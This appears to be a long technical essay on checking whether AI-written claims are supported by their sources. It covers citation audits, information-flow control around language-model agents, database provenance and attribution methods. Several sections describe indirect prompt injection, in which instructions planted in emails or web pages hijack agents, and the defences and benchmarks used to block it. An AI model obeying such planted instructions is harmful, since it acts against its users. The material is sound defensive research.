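These claims escape because a structural monitor, meaning code that enforces a rule on every output, checks form, while support depends on meaning. It can check whether a token is on the permitted list or whether a string occurs in the source, but the same meaning can be written in indefinitely many ways. "The bridge closed in March 2021" could become "the crossing shut in the third month of 2021", and a monitor that required the wording of Document 2 would reject that paraphrase. A monitor loose enough to accept it would still have to reject "the bridge has been closed since March 2021", which shares more words with the source but adds the claim that the bridge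 stayed closed.

A sentence is supported if a competent reader would take the documents to back it. The monitor is sound if it allows only supported sentences, and complete if it allows all of them. A rule that allows only copied sentences is close to sound, apart from quotations that mislead out of context, but it is very far from complete. A rule that allows everything is complete, but it is useless because it also allows every unsupported sentence.

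A designer therefore has to accept at least one of three limitations: the system restricts what the model may write, leaves some of the text unguarded, or relies on a judge of meaning that sometimes errs. Most systems combine these, for example by using slots for figures and a checker for the prose. How often a judge errs depends on the kind of mistake it has to catch. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, found that models caught 93–100% of legal citations to the wrong case but, in court opinions, only 37–61% of citations to the wrong page of the right case. Keeping fuller records doesn't avoid the choice, because a log of what an agent did often doesn't show which source supports which claim (*From Fluent to Verifiable*, 2026).

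The usual version of this argument is too hasty, though. A program that judges meaning also reads strings, so if working on form ruled out checking whether a source supports a claim, no computer could do it. The number of possible phrasings is not the real obstacle either. Arithmetic has infinitely many ways to write 28, such as 27 + 1 or 56 / 2, and a calculator can evaluate them because the rules of arithmetic fix the value of every expression.

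English has no comparable rules, and nobody has yet defined support precisely enough to prove that a checker will always judge it correctly in ordinary prose. Researchers can only measure how often a checker is right by comparing it with samples of human judgement, and people also disagree with each other. When Hirsch and colleagues had two people classify the citation errors in each of 50 sentences, the agreement between the two was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

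The difficulty disappears where exact rules exist. A short program could produce the appeal deadline from a field for whether a federal agency is a party. If the field is right and no other exception applies, the program prints the right number of days. A bridge register could likewise have one fixed sentence for each field. Someone would decide once that "The bridge opened in" correctly describes what `year_opened` records, and every later answer would depend on that decision. Narrow domains and formal languages avoid the difficulty this way because they lose little by limiting what can be stated. The register, for example, could not produce a sentence about corrosion unless someone had added a field for it.

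The argument also doesn't establish how often errors occur. Like a careful journalist whose articles no one checks, a model might work for years without misrepresenting a source, even if no monitor could guarantee it. The error rate can be low in a narrow domain. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* reports that retrieval cut content-level hallucination from 42% to 4% on questions about clinical guidelines, according to an automated judge.

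### What audits have found

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the audit closest to a fully slotted answer, tested fourteen models on 222 synthetic clinical questions from four American guidelines. The prompt required a word-for-word quotation after every claim, and code checked whether the quotation appeared in the cited section. Eleven of the fourteen models attached an exact or nearly exact quotation to more than 90% of their claims.

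Far fewer claims had quotations that backed every detail, with shares ranging from 13.2% to 78.3%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached a verified quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. In one case, it wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quoted recommendation for aspirin didn't include a starting time.

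Zhang and colleagues also sorted the shortfalls by type. Their counts for the fourteen models add up to 3,145 claims, of which 2,725 contained something that the quotation did not, 293 overstated the strength of a recommendation, 115 widened the group of patients, and 12 turned an association into a cause. Unsupported causal claims can also fall into the first group. "Because of corrosion" would count as an addition, since Document 2 mentions no association for the model to upgrade.

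Most of these claims had support in the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read. When a model searched those sections for the missing evidence, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. This figure is less certain than the check on quotations, because the same model had made the original judgments of support. Still, the usual failure seems to be a quotation that is too short for its claim. A reader who sees only the quotation can't verify the claim, but that is less serious than a made-up dose.

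Deep-research agents do worse when they cite whole web pages. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models on 130 research questions. For the eleven commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but only 39–77% of the cited claims passed a check against the page. When the models were allowed to search more, with the limit on tool calls raised from 2 to 150, the pass rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the quality of the links did not decline. Newer models have since replaced both.

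These rates partly reflect how the auditors assigned citations. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a model could be marked down for a sentence the citation was not intended to support. Other methods give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* mentions an evaluation in which 78% of OpenAI Deep Research's citations and 94% of those from Claude with search supported their claims.

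Hirsch and colleagues counted an uncited sentence as a failure if it needed a source, so their pass rate measures both whether citations support the sentences and whether sentences that need citations have them. On 20 questions, 58.7% of the sentences that needed a source passed in AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit. Hallucinations made up 95% of the failures in TrajectoryKit but only about 11% in MS-Agent, where some citations pointed to another agent's notes instead of a source. Replacing the notes in AI-Q with snippets, each copied from a single document, raised its pass rate on a larger set of 50 questions from 64.5% to 69.7%, but this gain is small relative to the standard errors of about four points.

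*OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 biomedical citations, all to existing records, from three models working as research agents. One judge model classified 15.9% of the citations as pointing to a paper that did not support the claim, and another classified 10.6% that way. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have rejected some citations whose support appears only in the body of the paper.

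Two careful audits of Google's AI Overviews produced very different results. In one, Agnoli and colleagues submitted 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and could score 12,175 cited statements. An automated classifier judged that the cited sources supported 47.1% of these statements. Because the classifier was stricter than human readers, the researchers corrected the figure to an estimated 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. One summary included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which appeared on none of the cited pages. A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation, which fail on coverage even if they are true.

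In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found only 11.0% of 98,020 claims unsupported in spring 2026. Their questions came from trending searches. More than half were about sport, and few were about health. They compared each claim with every page the summary cited, so a claim with the wrong citation could pass if another cited page supported it. They also counted loosely supported claims as consistent. One such claim gave 10:30 p.m. as the expected end of the 2026 Oscars, although the cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony.

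A rate of 11% comes to about 1.4 unsupported claims per summary. This is compatible with an analysis by Oumi, the company behind the classifier that Agnoli and colleagues used, which found that about half of the summaries contained facts missing from their sources. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi also found that accuracy improved when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

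The best-known figures for legal research tools are old. They come from *Hallucination-Free?*, which tested three commercial tools on 202 questions in the spring of 2024. Two of the tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to more than one question in six, and Westlaw's did so for a third of the questions. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations" at the time. This was a promise that the cited documents existed, and its tool did link to real ones.

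*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) still relies on those rates, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that new evaluations appear slowly while the field changes quickly. The problem persists. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court dealt with filings by someone who had relied on a Westlaw AI tool for legal propositions and admitted not checking them. It also cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker can't be used to calculate an error rate because no one knows how many filings used AI without trouble.

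All these audits compare finished sentences with sources, so they reveal little about where the claims came from, though Agnoli and colleagues did find a hint. Summaries without citations earned 40.4% of the physicians' points for accuracy and completeness, and summaries with citations earned 39.2%. A summary's score was also unrelated to how well the cited pages supported it. Gemini may have written much of the advice from parametric memory, or it may have written the answer first and looked for matching pages afterwards. The online sources may also have been too dated, or disagreed too much, to improve the answers. The researchers would have had to compare Gemini's answers with and without retrieval to tell these explanations apart.

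## Can taint tracking carry source labels through a language model?

Taint tracking could reveal more about a claim's origin than an audit can, because the labels are in place before the model reads the documents. Security researchers already run taint tracking around language models to stop indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page and an agent that reads them obeys. Their labels mark data as trusted or untrusted, secret or public. Replacing those marks with sets of documents takes little more than a change of notation, so their published rules also determine which source labels a model's answer would carry.

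### From a labelled message to a labelled action

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system called FIDES that tracks labels through an agent's conversation. An agent works in a loop. Software sends the whole conversation so far to the model, and the model either answers the user or asks for a tool, such as a search or an email program. If it asks for a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back. FIDES adds labels to this loop as follows:

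1. Every message enters with a label. The user's message normally gets the lowest label, trusted and public. A tool attaches labels to its result, either one for the whole result or one for each field.
2. The conversation takes the join of the labels of all its messages.
3. When the model responds, the response takes the label of everything in the prompt.
4. If the response asks for a tool, a policy engine checks the labels on the request and its arguments. A policy might allow the agent to send an email only if the request has a trusted label. FIDES blocks any request that fails.
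5. The tool's result takes the join of the labels on the request, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. The loop then returns to step 2.

Step 3 does not track what happens inside the model, so the response gets the email's label whether the model copied the email, summarised it or ignored it. Costa and colleagues chose this rule because they had no precise way to propagate labels through a model.

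How labels join depends on what they list. If they list the people who may read something, the join is an intersection. Microsoft's article *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that has read one email open to Alex and Priya and another open to Alex and Marco. Its reply gets the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send the reply to Marco on its own. If the labels list the people who could have written something, the join is a union. Costa and colleagues offer such a list of possible writers as a finer version of the trusted and untrusted marks, and it is already a crude record of sources.

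### Variables and one-bit answers

Under these rules, a single untrusted email makes every later request untrusted. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. With GPT-4o, an older model, policy checks cut a basic agent's completion rate from 98.8% to 37.5% on the banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on the Slack tasks.

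FIDES limits the damage by keeping restricted text out of the conversation. When a tool result would raise the conversation's label, the system stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the system replaces it with the text, which carries its own label, just before the tool runs. An agent can therefore forward three emails without the planning model reading them. The symbolic references in citation slots work much the same way.

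Sometimes the next step depends on what the text contains. The model can then open the variable, which brings the text and its label into the conversation. Alternatively, it can send a question about the variable to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can be made to answer in a fixed format. FIDES adds that format to the label. The formats form a lattice of their own:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string.

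A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information, a choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits, and a free-form string can carry an unbounded amount. Suppose the user wants a calendar event if any recent email asks for a meeting. The planning model requests a yes or no and reads only that bit. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which is passed directly to the calendar tool. A policy can let the agent act on one bit from untrusted emails because a single bit cannot contain an attacker's instructions.

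The type label does not show how much information has accumulated, though. The join of bool and bool is bool, so a conversation with ten yes/no answers has the same type label as one with a single answer, although ten answers can carry ten bits. The AgentDojo tests also left out the fixed formats, which the researchers considered unnecessary for most of the tasks, so the results are not evidence about the type lattice.

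The tests support the rest of the design. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either agent, excluding cases that the researchers thought AgentDojo had misjudged. With the checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent's on average, and 16 points higher with the stronger model o1.

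### What explicit secrecy leaves out

Costa and colleagues argue that their labelled loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than non-interference. Take one run of the agent and write everything it did to the stored data as a single function g. Let d₁ be the stored data at the start of that run, and let d₂ be any other data that agrees with d₁ on everything public. Explicit secrecy requires that

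g(d₁) =ᴸ g(d₂),

where =ᴸ means that the public parts are equal. The same g stands on both sides. Under non-interference, a run that started from d₂ could take a different path and perform different operations, and its public results would still have to match. Explicit secrecy applies the operations from the first run to d₂, whether or not the agent would have chosen them, so it cannot detect that the data determined the choice.

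The earlier program for the claim of absence shows the difference. Here the three documents are protected and the program's note is public. On a run where the documents list exactly one closure, g is the operation "set the note to this sentence". That operation produces the same note whatever the documents contain, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy. But if Document 3 had listed an additional closure in 1987, the note would not have contained the sentence.

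This kind of implicit flow occurs whenever a document affects which tools an agent uses. FIDES labels every request the model makes, but it can't label a request the model decides not to make. Fenton's program exploited the same gap. The researchers accept this gap because full non-interference would in practice forbid almost any public action once the agent had read something secret.

The formal definition is even narrower because it treats the conversation as part of the operations, not as stored data. Once a model copies a value from its prompt into a tool's argument, that value is a constant inside g. The label rules are stricter than the property here because they give the argument the labels of everything in the prompt.

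CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), separates planning from reading more sharply. One model takes the user's request and turns it into a program. A second model, without tools, reads the documents when the program calls for it, and the first model never receives the values that come back. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy that checks these records. The protection therefore depends on people writing those policies correctly. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) points out that without policies, CaMeL performs no dataflow checks.

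CaMeL's records are better for provenance than a single label for a whole conversation because ordinary code keeps the values separate, as in the small bridge program. That advantage ends when the second model reads several documents in one call and writes a paragraph about them.

### The bridge answer with source labels

None of these researchers uses labels to produce citations. What follows is an inference from their published rules, not a result that any of them reports. Give each document its own number as a label, give the question the empty label, and use union as the join. If one model call writes the whole answer, FIDES's rule for responses produces this:

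```
question                                         ∅
document 1                                       {1}
document 2                                       {2}
document 3                                       {3}

The bridge opened in 1962.                       {1, 2, 3}
It closed in March 2021 because of corrosion.    {1, 2, 3}
Repairs ran 28% over budget.                     {1, 2, 3}
No other closure has been recorded.              {1, 2, 3}
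```

The labels are sound about the context, leaving aside how the retriever chose the three documents. They are useless as citations, though, because anyone could have written them before the model generated any text. Only the claim of absence requires all three documents. Each label gives the reader three of what Wang and colleagues call "candidate" links, which indicate that a document may have contributed content but do not establish that it supports the claim.

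A language model computes the probability of each next word from the whole prompt, so an edit to Document 3 will usually change the probability of "1962" at least slightly. By the strict standard of non-interference, {1, 2, 3} is therefore the right label for the opening year. But the reader wants to know which document made a real difference, and that is a matter of degree. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists as an open challenge how to choose which parts of a prompt to label separately. One direction it proposes is to replace all-or-nothing labels with soft ones that measure how much information an output carries about each input.

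Even the label {1, 2, 3} leaves out a possible source, the model's weights. FIDES treats the model as a fixed function of its prompt and gives that function no label. This is reasonable for security, because the researchers assume that the model is trusted and public. For provenance, however, the weights are an input to every call, and "corrosion" may well have come from them. A complete label would be {1, 2, 3, W}, with W for the weights, but W would have to appear on every sentence, including the one about 1962, so it would not show how much a particular claim relied on them. Finding that out takes an experiment.

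Hiding the documents in variables can make the omission more misleading. Suppose the system gives the quarantined model only Document 2 and asks why the bridge closed. Documents 1 and 3 are not in the prompt, so the answer gets the label {2}. If the model answers "corrosion", the label looks like a precise citation to Document 2, even though that document gives no cause.

Limiting the answer's type doesn't help either. If the question is whether corrosion closed the bridge, a one-bit "yes" is enough to make an unsupported claim. Type limits reduce how much a hostile document can steer an agent, but even a one-bit claim needs a correct source.

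FIDES normally checks labels against its policies only before it runs a tool, because Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless. For citations, the reply is the most important output to check.

### Labels that follow decisions

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, checks what the user sees and also keeps labels for decisions. For each request, a model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan can contain only six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, having a quarantined model process text, displaying something, branching and looping. A checker works through the plan and computes every label in advance.

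To cover implicit flows, the checker keeps a control-flow label, pc, for the decisions that led to the current step. In the notation of source sets, a step that uses the values x₁ to xₙ gets

label(step) = pc ∪ label(x₁) ∪ … ∪ label(xₙ),

and inside a branch the checker replaces pc with pc ∪ label(condition). The claim of absence, displayed only after a count over all three documents, therefore gets {1, 2, 3}. Fenton's trick fails because a variable set inside a branch does not exist outside it.

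When a displayed item violates the policy, SPA replaces it with a redaction marker and shows the rest. A citation system could use the same mechanism to withhold any item whose label lists more than, say, two documents. It would still show an overrun that code had computed from Documents 2 and 3. But text from the quarantined model inherits the labels of everything the model read, so if one call had written the whole bridge answer, the reader would see only a redaction marker.

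SPA can also mislabel text that comes from the planning model's parametric memory. It gives words that the planner writes directly into the plan the label of the user's question, because the planner sees only trusted input. If the planner wrote "because of corrosion" from memory into a display step, the label would attribute the phrase to the person who asked about the bridge.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 949 attack runs. Switching on the label checks reduced successful attacks from 0.4% to zero and task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. Planning before reading had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so the test shows little about what the labels add to security. The effect on task completion is much clearer, with about 53% of runs ending because the plan failed a label check, usually by passing text from an untrusted source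 to a tool that required trusted input.

### Summaries, files and memory

Suppose an agent summarises the three bridge documents on Monday, saves the summary and uses it on Friday to answer a question. If no label was stored with the file, Friday's tracker has to treat the summary as a new document and cannot trace it back to the three originals. Some of MS-Agent's citations likewise led only to another agent's notes. If the label was stored, the summary still has {1, 2, 3}. When Friday's agent also reads a fourth document, the tracker labels the whole answer {1, 2, 3, 4}, even if the answer only repeats the opening year.

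SPA stores each result with its label. Later planners receive a description of the result but not its content, and a plan that retrieves the result also gets its label. Girrens and Wang tested this by splitting each AgentDojo task into two to five successive requests. When an earlier request had stored the necessary result, a later plan retrieved it in 89.9% of cases with label checks and 95.4% without. The checks again lowered task completion, from 62.5% to 35.3%.

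Files are harder to track because agents often handle them through the shell, the text interface for running programs, and nobody can reliably tell from a command which files it will touch. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, therefore built a shell that watches each command as it runs. A monitor in the operating system records the files that the command opens, and a network proxy records the sites it contacts. Everything the command writes gets the label

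label(conversation) ∪ label(arguments) ∪ labels of all files opened ∪ labels of all sites contacted.

Flowsh stores the label with the file itself, so it survives into later sessions. The system also lets developers define their own labels by supplying a comparison, a join and a top label. Document sets would fit with hardly any work:

```
leq(a, b)  = a is a subset of b
join(a, b) = a ∪ b
top        = every document in the collection
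```

Flowsh falls back on the top label when its monitor misses a file access. With these definitions, one missed record would be enough to attribute the output to the entire collection.

Kim and colleagues identify three ways Flowsh attaches too many labels even when the monitor misses nothing. Flowsh counts files that a command opened but never read, gives every output the labels of every input, and ignores the order of reading and writing. If a command copied the opening year from Document 1 into a note and only then opened Document 3, the note would still get the labels {1, 3}. Each file also has a single set of labels for all its contents, so a long file of research notes would eventually list every document that contributed to any part of it.

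Labels this coarse can still be useful for security. The researchers ran GPT-6.2 Sol three times on each of 17 office tasks and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. They compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that requested approval for every action it could not guarantee to be safe. Flowsh needed 1.2 approvals per completed office task, against 6.7 for the sandbox, and 0.4 against 9.7 on Terminal-Bench. It completed fewer tasks, 88.2% against 96.1% of the office tasks and 67.8% against 77.5% on Terminal-Bench. An idealised approver that always recognised attacks decided each request, so real users might do worse.

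With no person to approve actions, Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks on the office tasks. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Asking a person for approval is workable when the decision is whether to send one file to one address, but it would not work for a sentence whose label lists forty documents, because the person would have to read them all.

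A better arrangement of agents can slow the spread of labels, but only to a limited extent. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents with memory, without running a language model. Every agent permanently took on the most sensitive label it encountered. In most simulations, each task had 20 tool calls, some of which introduced sensitive data, and the researchers measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

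Labels spread further when messages passed through intermediaries. With five agents and four sensitive calls, relaying messages through a central agent did about 5 percentage points worse than using exactly the direct links the task required. Dividing the work among more agents helped, and so did giving all the sensitive calls to a few of them, but no arrangement prevented the spread.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, a controlled way of removing labels. Someone with authority over secret data can decide to release it, but nobody has that authority over provenance, because removing "3" from a label amounts to claiming as fact that Document 3 did not matter. Methods such as *Sightline* (2026) try to establish such claims by estimating which inputs a model used.

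### Reconstructing the path afterwards

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which infers information flows from the log of a finished run. It saves labels alongside anything the agent writes to memory, so it can trace flows from one session to another. When the log shows a sensitive action, such as sending an email or writing a report, NeuroTaint compares the content of that action with each earlier source that could have reached it. It first checks whether a unique marker it added to the source reappears, then looks for overlapping text, then for similar meaning across the whole source, and finally for similar meaning in individual chunks.

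If none of these tests finds a match, NeuroTaint looks for implicit influence. It replaces the source with a neutral placeholder and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action. This resembles the removal test for origin, except that NeuroTaint relies on the model's prediction instead of rerunning the agent.

The researchers also built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Half the scenarios are designed so that a source reaches or influences the action. With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model, NeuroTaint detected 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, for a recall of 0.935 and a precision of 0.921. It found 37 of the 40 implicit flows and 28 of the 30 that crossed sessions or agents.

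Cai and colleagues report that FIDES did far worse than NeuroTaint, with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.522 against 0.928. That comparison is hard to accept as a test of FIDES's rules, because their version of FIDES looked for known paths between particular tools and flagged nothing in four of the frameworks. The published rule would have put an untrusted label on any action the model chose after reading an untrusted page, whether or not words from the page reappeared. A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have had a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.667. Conservative labels flag too much, but this baseline missed 92 of the 200 real flows as well as raising 106 false alarms.

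For citations, NeuroTaint's false alarms matter more than its overall score. TaintBench has 14 scenarios in which the output is on the same topic as a source but did not come from it, and NeuroTaint wrongly reported a flow in all 14. It raised one false alarm in the six scenarios where the model could have written the text from general knowledge, but six is a small sample. The researchers also raised the similarity threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 for what they call safe-control policies. If those policies covered the scenarios without a flow, the reported figure overstates the method's precision.

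A retriever picks passages because they resemble the question, so they usually share a topic with the answer. If the model wrote "1962" from memory while Document 1 was in its prompt, the sentence would match Document 1 in wording and meaning, and NeuroTaint would probably report a flow that never took place.

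## How can one sentence be traced to the passages that influenced it?

NeuroTaint can only estimate flows from similar wording because a language model doesn't record how it used each passage. A database can keep such a record, and its queries combine a few operators, such as selecting rows, joining two tables or merging two lists, each with a fixed meaning. Software can therefore trace a result to its sources by following the steps that produced it.

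### Exact lineage in a database

Suppose someone enters the bridge documents into tables, one row per document, and a query for the opening year of every bridge that closed in 2021 returns 1962. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance for such a result. The where-provenance of 1962 is the year field in Document 1, because the query took the value from that location, which is an explicit flow. The why-provenance is all the source data that influenced the existence of the result. It also includes Document 2, because the query would have returned nothing if the bridge had not closed in 2021, and this dependence on the query's condition is an implicit flow.

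How-provenance adds a record of how the rows combined. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, survey all three kinds. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen gave how-provenance an algebraic form in 2007, the provenance polynomial. Each source row gets a variable. When a result needs several rows together, the database multiplies their variables, and when either of two rows would do, it adds them. Let a fourth document, an old newspaper article, also say that the bridge opened in 1962. Then:

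```
28% overrun                                   d2 · d3
opened in 1962                                d1 + d4
opening year of a bridge that ran over budget (d1 + d4) · d2 · d3

= d1·d2·d3 + d4·d2·d3
```

Each term in the last line is one complete way to derive the result. The polynomial can be used to test whether the result depends on a document without running the query again. Setting d1 to 0 and the other variables to 1 gives 1, so the result can still be derived without Document 1. Setting only d2 to 0 gives 0, so the result requires Document 2. A source label for the same result would be {1, 2, 3, 4}, which doesn't show that Documents 1 and 4 can replace each other while Documents 2 and 3 are both essential.

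These polynomials cover queries that select, join, rename and merge data. A claim of absence, such as "no other closure has been recorded", requires negation, which is not one of these operations, so explaining it takes additional methods even in a database.

A database tracks provenance by applying a known rule at each operator. For example, it multiplies d2 by d3 when it joins two rows. A language model has no equivalent step. It mixes numbers derived from every passage in layer after layer, and nothing in that arithmetic marks one operation as a join and another as a choice between alternatives. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) concludes that one cannot track provenance while the model computes its answer and has to reverse-engineer it afterwards. In practice, this means changing the passages and observing what happens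 to the output.

### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest such experiment is leave-one-out. Let s be a sentence in the answer and C the set of retrieved passages. Write p(s | C) for the probability that the model writes s, given those passages, the question and the earlier part of the answer. The score of passage dᵢ is the drop in log-probability when it is missing:

LOO(dᵢ) = log p(s | C) − log p(s | C without dᵢ).

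The software feeds the model the original sentence word by word, first with all the original documents and then with one removed, and adds up the words' log-probabilities each time. It does not need to generate a new answer. If "The bridge opened in 1962" has probability 0.98 with all the documents and 0.02 without Document 1, then Document 1 scores ln(0.98 / 0.02) = 3.89. If removing Document 2 lowers the probability only to 0.97, Document 2 scores 0.01.

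When a sentence needs two documents, their leave-one-out scores add up to more than their combined effect. Suppose the sentence about the 28% has probability 0.90 with both Documents 2 and 3 and 0.01 if either or both are missing. Each document then scores ln 90 = 4.5, but removing both lowers the log-probability by the same 4.5. Leave-one-out assigns the whole effect to each factor of the product d2 · d3.

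Faizan and Alharthi had to use a rougher version in ProvenAI, because their software did not expose the model's probabilities. ProvenAI scores each removal by how far the regenerated answer differs from the original:

φ = 0.8 × (change in the words) + 0.2 × (change in the citations).

Each change is one minus the overlap, which is the number of items the two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. Faizan and Alharthi prove that if the model is confident and always picks the most likely word, a changed word reflects a real shift in the model's probabilities. The probabilities can also shift without changing any word.

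In the question about Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood, the cited passage that seemed to have little effect may have had a strong one. The mean score was 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. If that mean covers all ten documents, every score must have been at least 0.65, so removing the cited passage also changed most of the output. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that the uncited passages had influence because those about other American film-makers helped to stabilise the answer. But a small model that rewords its answer after any change to the prompt would produce much the same scores.

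How often citations differ from the passages that influenced an answer remains unknown. Faizan and Alharthi ran ProvenAI on 7,405 questions, but they turned off the removal test because testing ten documents takes about eleven runs per question. The citations scored 71.55% on average against the benchmark's list of correct sources, while only 53.53% of the answers were correct.

### Fitting a model to random removals

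Leave-one-out becomes expensive when the units are sentences and a context contains hundreds of them. *ContextCite* removes many sentences at once, at random, and works out afterwards which removals mattered:

1. Split the context into n sentences.
2. Keep each sentence with probability one half. Record the choice as a list v of ones and zeros, and compute f(v), the probability of the target statement given only the sentences kept. Repeat this 32 times.
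3. Convert each probability to its logit, log(f / (1 − f)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, while a linear formula can produce any number, so the logit is easier to fit.
4. Find the weights for which b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ best predicts the logits.

The weight wᵢ is the score of sentence i. The fitting method, LASSO, minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty λ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which pushes most weights to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which adapts the recipe, notes that the method can therefore work with fewer removals than there are sources. In one example in *ContextCite*, 32 removals were enough for an article of 98 sentences. In theory, the number of removals needed grows in proportion to k log n, where k is the number of sentences the statement depends on.

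The researchers tested ContextCite with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on news summaries and on questions about Wikipedia articles or several documents combined. Removing the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest consistently lowered the probability of the statement at least as much as removing those chosen by leave-one-out, similarity of meaning, gradients or attention (the weight the model gives to earlier words as it writes). Attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. When the researchers planted instructions in the context that took over the answer, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that it finds strong causes, though a planted command influences an answer much more than an ordinary sentence does.

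Tracing an answer with 32 removals takes about 32 times as much compute as generating it, but the removals can run in parallel, and the same removals can be used for every sentence in the answer.

ContextCite has a known weakness with sentences that follow from earlier ones. Suppose the bridge answer had first stated the £3.2 million budget and the £4.1 million bill, and then said that repairs ran 28% over. The earlier sentence stays in the prompt whenever ContextCite removes passages, so the model can still compute 28% without Documents 2 and 3, and both may score close to zero. Taint tracking would still link the 28% claim to both documents, because the earlier sentence would carry its labels forward. A ContextCite user would have to notice that the claim depends on the earlier sentence and trace that sentence too.

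Removal can also change the meaning of the text that remains. *ContextCite* gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. The linear formula may fit badly, but users can check this by leaving a few removals out of the fit and testing whether the weights predict their effects.

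### Testing a citation for necessity and sufficiency

A citation often names several passages, so it makes sense to test them as a set. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, define two tests for a set of cited sentences E:

necessity(E) = log p(s | C) − log p(s | C without E)

sufficiency(E) = log p(s | E) − log p(s | C).

Necessity is leave-one-out applied to the whole set. Sufficiency keeps only the cited text and checks whether the statement is still likely, so a value near zero or above is good. When the two are added, the term for the full context cancels:

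score(E) = log p(s | E) − log p(s | C without E).

If the sentence about the 28% cites only Document 2, the citation passes the necessity test but fails the sufficiency test, because nobody can compute an overrun from the budget alone. Citing Documents 2 and 3 passes both tests, but so does citing Documents 1, 2 and 3, because the formula doesn't penalise unnecessary citations.

Chuang and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the score for training. Their system generated ten candidate citations for each statement, discarded most candidates longer than 384 tokens and kept the one with the highest score. It then trained a model to prefer these citations to its original ones. The preferred citations tended to be slightly longer, so without a correction the model learned to cite more text. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-document questions, this made its citations worse than before training.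 The researchers fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until the lengths matched.

With this correction, the method raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 79.1 in an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned to cite. Citation F1 combines how fully the cited text supports each statement with how many of the citations are relevant. On HotpotQA, choosing candidates by necessity alone raised F1 from 64.1 to 66.6, by sufficiency alone to 67.0, and by the sum of the two to 68.8.

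These gains measure how well the cited text supports each statement, because GPT-4o graded the citations by comparing the two. Nobody measured whether the trained model had used the passages it cited. ContextCite looks for the passages that caused a statement and doesn't check whether they support it. It still achieved a respectable F1 on the same benchmark, 64.3 with 32 removals and 68.9 with 256, on a different version of the underlying model.

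### When two passages state the same fact

Return to the fourth document, which repeats the opening year. Suppose the sentence "The bridge opened in 1962" has probability 0.98 whenever Document 1 or Document 4 is in the prompt and 0.02 when neither is. Documents 2 and 3 make no difference. SelfCite's tests then give these values:

| Documents tested | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
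| Document 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
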